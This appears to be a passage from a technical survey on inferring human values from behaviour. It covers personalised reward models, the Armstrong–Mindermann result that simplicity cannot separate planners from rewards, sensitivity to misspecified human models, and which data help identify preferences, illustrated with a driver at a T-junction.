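If the hidden context is which person is judging, the developer can give the reward model that information. In the two-answer example, showing A to the 80% who prefer it and B to the rest gives an average value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, which is higher than the average from showing everyone A or showing everyone B.

Training a separate reward model for each person takes a lot of data. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, share most of the work between people:

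r(answer, person) = Σ w_k(person) × φ_k(answer)

The features φ_k are properties of an answer that the model learns from everyone's choices, and the weights w_k describe how much one person cares about each. For a new user, the system keeps the features fixed and learns only the weights from a few examples. In tests with language models, the benefit grew with the number of annotators and how much they disagreed.

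Their theory suggests spreading a fixed number of comparisons over as many people as possible, ideally with one comparison each. That makes the sample more representative, but some people still have to judge several pairs, for the same reason as at the T-junction. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) avoid identifying the original annotators by learning common directions of preference from the anonymous crowd and fitting them to each new user later.

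The strongest results for personalised rewards come from simulated people. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods and found that accuracy differed by up to 36% when users strongly disagreed. One simulated user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. An ordinary reward model predicted this user's preferences poorly, while a separate model learned them well. But on real people's judgements of summaries, nearly all the methods did about equally well. The majority vote already matched each of the five annotators 81% to 87% of the time, so there was little left to gain from personalisation.

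Where personalisation helped most, it also reduced scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) answers that developers can personalise within fixed safety limits, and that high average satisfaction hides the users whom a single model serves badly. This is reasonable, but developers would have to show that the limits hold after the additional training.

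More recent tests are not encouraging either. For *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), Ma, Gao and colleagues wrote pairs of answers in which one met a particular user's wishes and the other avoided them. The best general model picked the right answer about 76% of the time without information about the user, probably in part because human raters also found the preferred answers somewhat more helpful in general. Models trained for personalisation reached at most 68%, though the benchmark puts them at a disadvantage by including only one question per user. Adding a user's past questions made general models less accurate, but their accuracy recovered and often improved when another model first turned those questions into a list of what the user probably wanted.

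*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes choose an answer without having any underlying preference, so a reward model fitted to one person's choices may learn the noise in them. Repeated judgements would help detect this, but Dong and colleagues could not measure how consistent the human annotators were because the dataset had none.

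## Deciding what behaviour can show about values

The difficulties so far have usually come from an incomplete record. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Christiano instead imagines a computer with unlimited processing power and a complete table of what one person would do after any sequence of observations. The *easy goal inference problem* is to find any reasonable description of roughly what that person wants, given these resources. It is easy only because data and computing power are no longer limited, and Christiano considers it wide open.

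The table lists what a driver would do at the T-junction in every situation, including after a phone call from home or with the left road closed. But it doesn't show which actions are mistakes. If she turns left, swears and turns round, the table contains all three actions, and someone still has to decide that the swearing means the turn was wrong.

A system that only has to match an expert doesn't need such a column. Christiano is concerned with systems that should do better than people, which need a way to decide what to keep from human behaviour and what to drop. Better predictions don't help, because a perfect model of the driver also reproduces her wrong turns. He accepts that simple assumptions about errors are good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, but doubts that they are good enough for designing a city or running a company.

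### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this worry into a theorem. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's reasoning, habits and biases. A pair explains the person if

p(R) = π

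where π is the person's actual policy. The observer knows π exactly and has to work out p and R.

Suppose a driver always turns left at the junction. At least three pairs explain this perfectly.

| Planner | Reward | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for left, 0 for right | Turning left |
| Perverse: takes the action with the lowest reward | -1 for left, 0 for right | Turning right |
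| Indifferent: turns left whatever the reward is | 0 for both | Either turn |

The indifferent planner ignores the reward, so it produces the same driving whether the driver loves left turns or hates them. A planner like this exists for any policy and can be paired with any reward, which means behaviour alone can't rule out any reward. Watching the driver for longer wouldn't help, because this holds even when the observer knows everything she would do.

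Not knowing a person's reward can lead to large losses. Suppose rewards range from -1 to 1, and a car that knows nothing about the driver's reward has to choose between left and right for her. If it turns left with probability q, it loses 2q on average when left is worth -1 and right is worth 1, and 2(1 - q) when the values are reversed. Its safest choice is to toss a coin, which still loses 1 on average, half of the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general proof that, whatever a system does, some reward makes its loss at least half of the largest possible one.

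### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several explanations fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. A driver who wants to go left and does so sounds much simpler than a perverse one, but the perverse explanation needs only two extra minus signs. If -p is the planner that reverses a reward before using it, then

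(-p)(-R) = p(R) = π

Every sensible explanation of a person therefore has a counterpart of almost the same length in which the person wants the exact opposite.

The three pairs in the table are all about as short as an explanation can be. Running the planner on the reward turns a program for any pair that fits into a program for π, so the shortest program for π can't be much longer than the shortest program for any such pair. A few more lines then turn that program for π into any of the three pairs, such as "ignore the reward and follow π".

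How short those few lines are depends on the programming language. An engineer could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible explanation and every other explanation takes a million characters. The sensible explanation would then be the simplest, but only because the engineer had built the answer into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a reward or running a planner, add at most a small constant c to a program's length. Ordinary programming languages seem to meet this requirement, but researchers have not agreed on what counts as a reasonable language.

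Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation is longer than these three. A sensible planner has to specify how strongly each bias acts. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to specify which actions were mistakes, and people's judgements about that vary between cultures and even within one person. If these details made the sensible explanation 100 bits longer than the indifferent one, it would start out about 10³⁰ times less probable, because the usual simplicity rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. Even if the argument about length were wrong, simplicity would still not distinguish the sensible explanation from its reversed counterpart.

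Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time doesn't exclude the indifferent driver, because her planner takes no longer to run than π. An engineer could require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three pairs. But an explanation in which the driver is indifferent in some situations and rational in others could still meet this requirement, by dividing the complexity between the planner and the reward.

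### What normative assumptions add

People constantly infer each other's goals and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour. These *normative assumptions* concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Examples are that people seldom set out for places they hate, and that a driver who soon turns round has made a mistake. An engineer makes the second assumption when using later corrections to identify slips.

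An observer might also look at how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand and calls instead of folding. She may want Bob's money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and for this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could tell which reward she was pursuing from her code. A version playing for money estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. A version playing to lose estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below one half. But this works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and a human brain has no labelled variables.

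The theorem allows every conceivable planner, including people who always do what they least want. It proves that some assumption is necessary, but a modest one may be enough for everyday tasks. At the junction, assuming that drivers mostly try to get where they want to go excludes both the perverse driver and the indifferent one. The smoker described by Steinhardt and Evans is a harder case, because people disagree about whether his smoking is a mistake.

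### How wrong the model of a person can be

No assumption about human errors will be exactly right, so an engineer needs to know how much harm an inaccurate one does. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out which inaccurate assumptions still produce a usable reward. They count an inferred reward as usable if it leads to the same best policies as the true one or, under a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

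The Boltzmann-rational model meets the looser standard for anyone who takes the best action most often and every other action occasionally. Suppose four exits are worth 5, 3, 1 and 0 units to a driver, who takes the best one 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. With β = 1, the model infers that the best exit is worth log 7, or about 1.95, units more than each of the others, and that the others are equal. It correctly identifies the best exit, but not which one she would want if that exit closed. The model is guaranteed to meet the stricter standard only if people are Boltzmann-rational, though the engineer may have the wrong β. A model that assumes people always act optimally is guaranteed to meet either standard only if they make no errors.

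Errors about how people value the future are more serious. The *discount factor* γ is the weight someone gives to a reward that comes one step later. Skalse and Abate prove that the usual models can't guarantee either standard if the engineer is wrong about γ or about what each action leads to.

Suppose a driver has a discount factor of 0.91 and values the left turn 5 units above the right, but the engineer assumes a discount factor of 0.9. Under that assumption, one reward that fits her behaviour includes the 5 units, a bonus of 900 for entering the left road and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With 0.9, the bonus and the penalty cancel, because 900 - 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. With 0.91, they add up to -10, so the left turn is worth -5, and a car that plans with this reward and the driver's true discount factor turns right.

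Small errors can have large effects on the inferred reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure these effects with a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike. Even the slightest error in γ can produce a distance of about 0.5, which they consider very large, and a slight error in the observed behaviour can produce a distance close to 1. With β = 1, a driver who prefers left by 0.01 units turns left 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers right by 0.01 units turns left 49.75% of the time. An observer could easily confuse the two, although their preferences are opposite.

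These are worst cases, and a large distance doesn't always mean a large loss. Neither of the last two drivers cares much which way the car goes. The bonus of 900 would do harm, but few people would find such a reward plausible. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out implausible rewards may avoid some of these failures, as long as the true reward isn't one of them.

### When a better model gives a better reward

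Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too prove that a nearly correct model of a person can lead to a very wrong reward. But their proof uses an imaginary person who departs from the model only at the exact actions in the recording, which is an unlikely coincidence. Under an extra condition, they prove that

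expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the average KL divergence between the person's true action probabilities and the model's. The constant c describes how sharply the probability of an action changes with the reward. If an engineer halves D, the limit on the error halves too. Roughly, the condition is that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. This is often true, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where it is false.

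Their most realistic test used a game in which ten people tried to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they moved far enough sideways. The team trained a policy to imitate all ten players and treated it as the true human behaviour. They inferred the pad's position with a series of models, starting with one that assumed near-perfect piloting and gradually mixing in more of the human policy. The inferred position became more accurate as the model came closer to the human policy, and small errors in the model never caused large errors in the position.

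This is encouraging, but the pad's horizontal position was the only unknown. The team assumed that everyone wanted to land on it, which excludes perverse pilots and strange bonuses. Combining ten players into one policy could also hide differences between them, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that reward learning doesn't specify whose reward to learn. Skalse and Abate object to Hong and colleagues' use of squared distance to measure error. By that measure, the two drivers with opposite preferences of 0.01 are almost identical, while drivers who prefer left by 5 and by 500 units are far apart.

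### Learning people's biases from data

An engineer could also try to learn the planner instead of assuming one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a neural network and twelve kinds of simulated agent, which moved around small grids with rewards on seven squares. Some agents were rational, and others were short-sighted, overconfident or tempted by nearby rewards. Half of them also acted with random noise. Shah and colleagues scored the inferred reward by how much true reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on that inference, as a percentage of the maximum.

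Because of the impossibility result, Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. In one version, they supplied the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks, so the network could learn how the agent planned before inferring the rewards for the other 1,000. In the other, they supplied no rewards but first trained the network to plan rationally, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The two versions scored an average of 89.5% and 86.4%, respectively. The same type of network scored 79.7% when they assumed the agent was Boltzmann-rational and 67.0% when they assumed it was optimal.

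The network was also an imperfect planner. For a rational agent, exact planning scored 98.1% and the learned planners scored about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning biases. Their full results are more mixed. Exact planning did very well on most agents without noise, even biased ones, but it failed badly on some of the noisy ones and averaged only 71.9% over all twelve agents. The learned planners handled noise much better.

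The same experiments support Christiano's point about prediction. The table shows results for the rational agent. The prediction figures come from new grids with the same rewards but different walls. They are fairly low, partly because several actions are often equally good.

| Planner | Actions predicted correctly | Reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Learned, after training to be rational | 63.6% | 88.5% |
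| Learned, with no such training | 72.4% | 2.6% |

Training without any assumption about the agent's rationality produced the planner that predicted the agent best. That planner and the reward learned with it explained the behaviour together, but the reward had almost nothing to do with what the agent wanted.

Biases can even make goals easier to infer if the observer knows about the biases. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a person who could collect one of two rewards by passing close to a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer which one it is.

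### Which further data would help

Three problems can make a person's values unclear, and each needs different data.

| What is unclear | Example at the junction | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Which person or intention an action came from | Sixty drivers want to go left and forty want to go right | Identities, stated destinations, repeated choices with the same goal |
| Which of a person's actions were mistakes | A driver turns left although her home is on the right | Tasks with known goals, deliberate tests, response times |
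| Which of several rewards a person has, when all of them lead to the same behaviour | A driver may like the left road or may live on it | Choices in different surroundings |

Of these three problems, a complete record of each person would remove only mixed intentions. Christiano's table describes one person and includes everything that person has observed, so no one else's destination can get mixed up with theirs.

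When several rewards fit the same behaviour, observing the person in different environments helps distinguish them. If the city builds a faster route to the driver's house that starts with a right turn, she will take it if she was turning left to get home, but keep turning left if she likes the left road. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites earlier work showing that data from several environments reduce this ambiguity. Some ambiguity always remains but does no harm. For example, doubling every reward leaves the ranking of all the options unchanged.

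If an engineer can't vary the surroundings, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) suggests keeping the *feasible set*, which is every reward that fits the data, and choosing the plan that does best under the least favourable reward in it. This is sensible when the set is small. But if the engineer allows every possible planner, the set contains every reward, and the car at the junction can again only choose at random.

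Watching a driver in new surroundings doesn't by itself reveal her mistakes, because a perverse planner can explain her behaviour anywhere. Tasks with known goals are more useful. In an example from *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a player who is serving gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing. Since the reward is known, the player's choices can reveal what the player believes will happen. Similarly, an engineer could ask a driver to go to a particular address and see where she goes wrong. This assumes that she makes the same kinds of error when her goal is unknown, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. She may also be improving, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier methods for uncertain or error-prone people assume fixed policies.

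Sometimes the observer has to intervene. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who repeatedly chooses between options and learns which ones work. Suppose two options succeed 80% and 40% of the time, but the person notices only half of the successes. This person behaves exactly like someone who notices every success but whose options succeed 40% and 20% of the time, so an observer cannot tell the two apart from any record of their choices.

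A test can detect *confirmation bias*, a tendency to overlook evidence against what one already believes. If the tester makes a trusted option fail several times in a row, an accurate person gives up on it, while a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. The test doesn't detect the person who misses half the successes, because a run of failures contains no successes to miss. Biechy and colleagues support their argument with proofs and simulations, but deliberately causing failures may be unacceptable with real users.

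Response times are easier to collect. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) studies people who compare two answers and may not notice the difference that matters. If β is a person's attention and d is the true difference in value, the choices again reveal only the product βd, at least when nothing else influences them. People choose the better answer about 60% of the time when d = 4 and β = 0.1, which is a serious difference that is hard to see. They do so equally often when d = 0.4 and β = 1, where the answers are nearly equal. In a dataset of visual comparisons, response times carried information about the size of the difference that the choices alone did not.

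Xing also analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from different chatbots. No single set of scores could reproduce the votes, even allowing for chance. His theory predicts this if people pay more attention to some comparisons than to others, but pooling the votes of people who want different things can produce the same pattern. Researchers would need repeated votes from the same people to find out how much each cause contributes.
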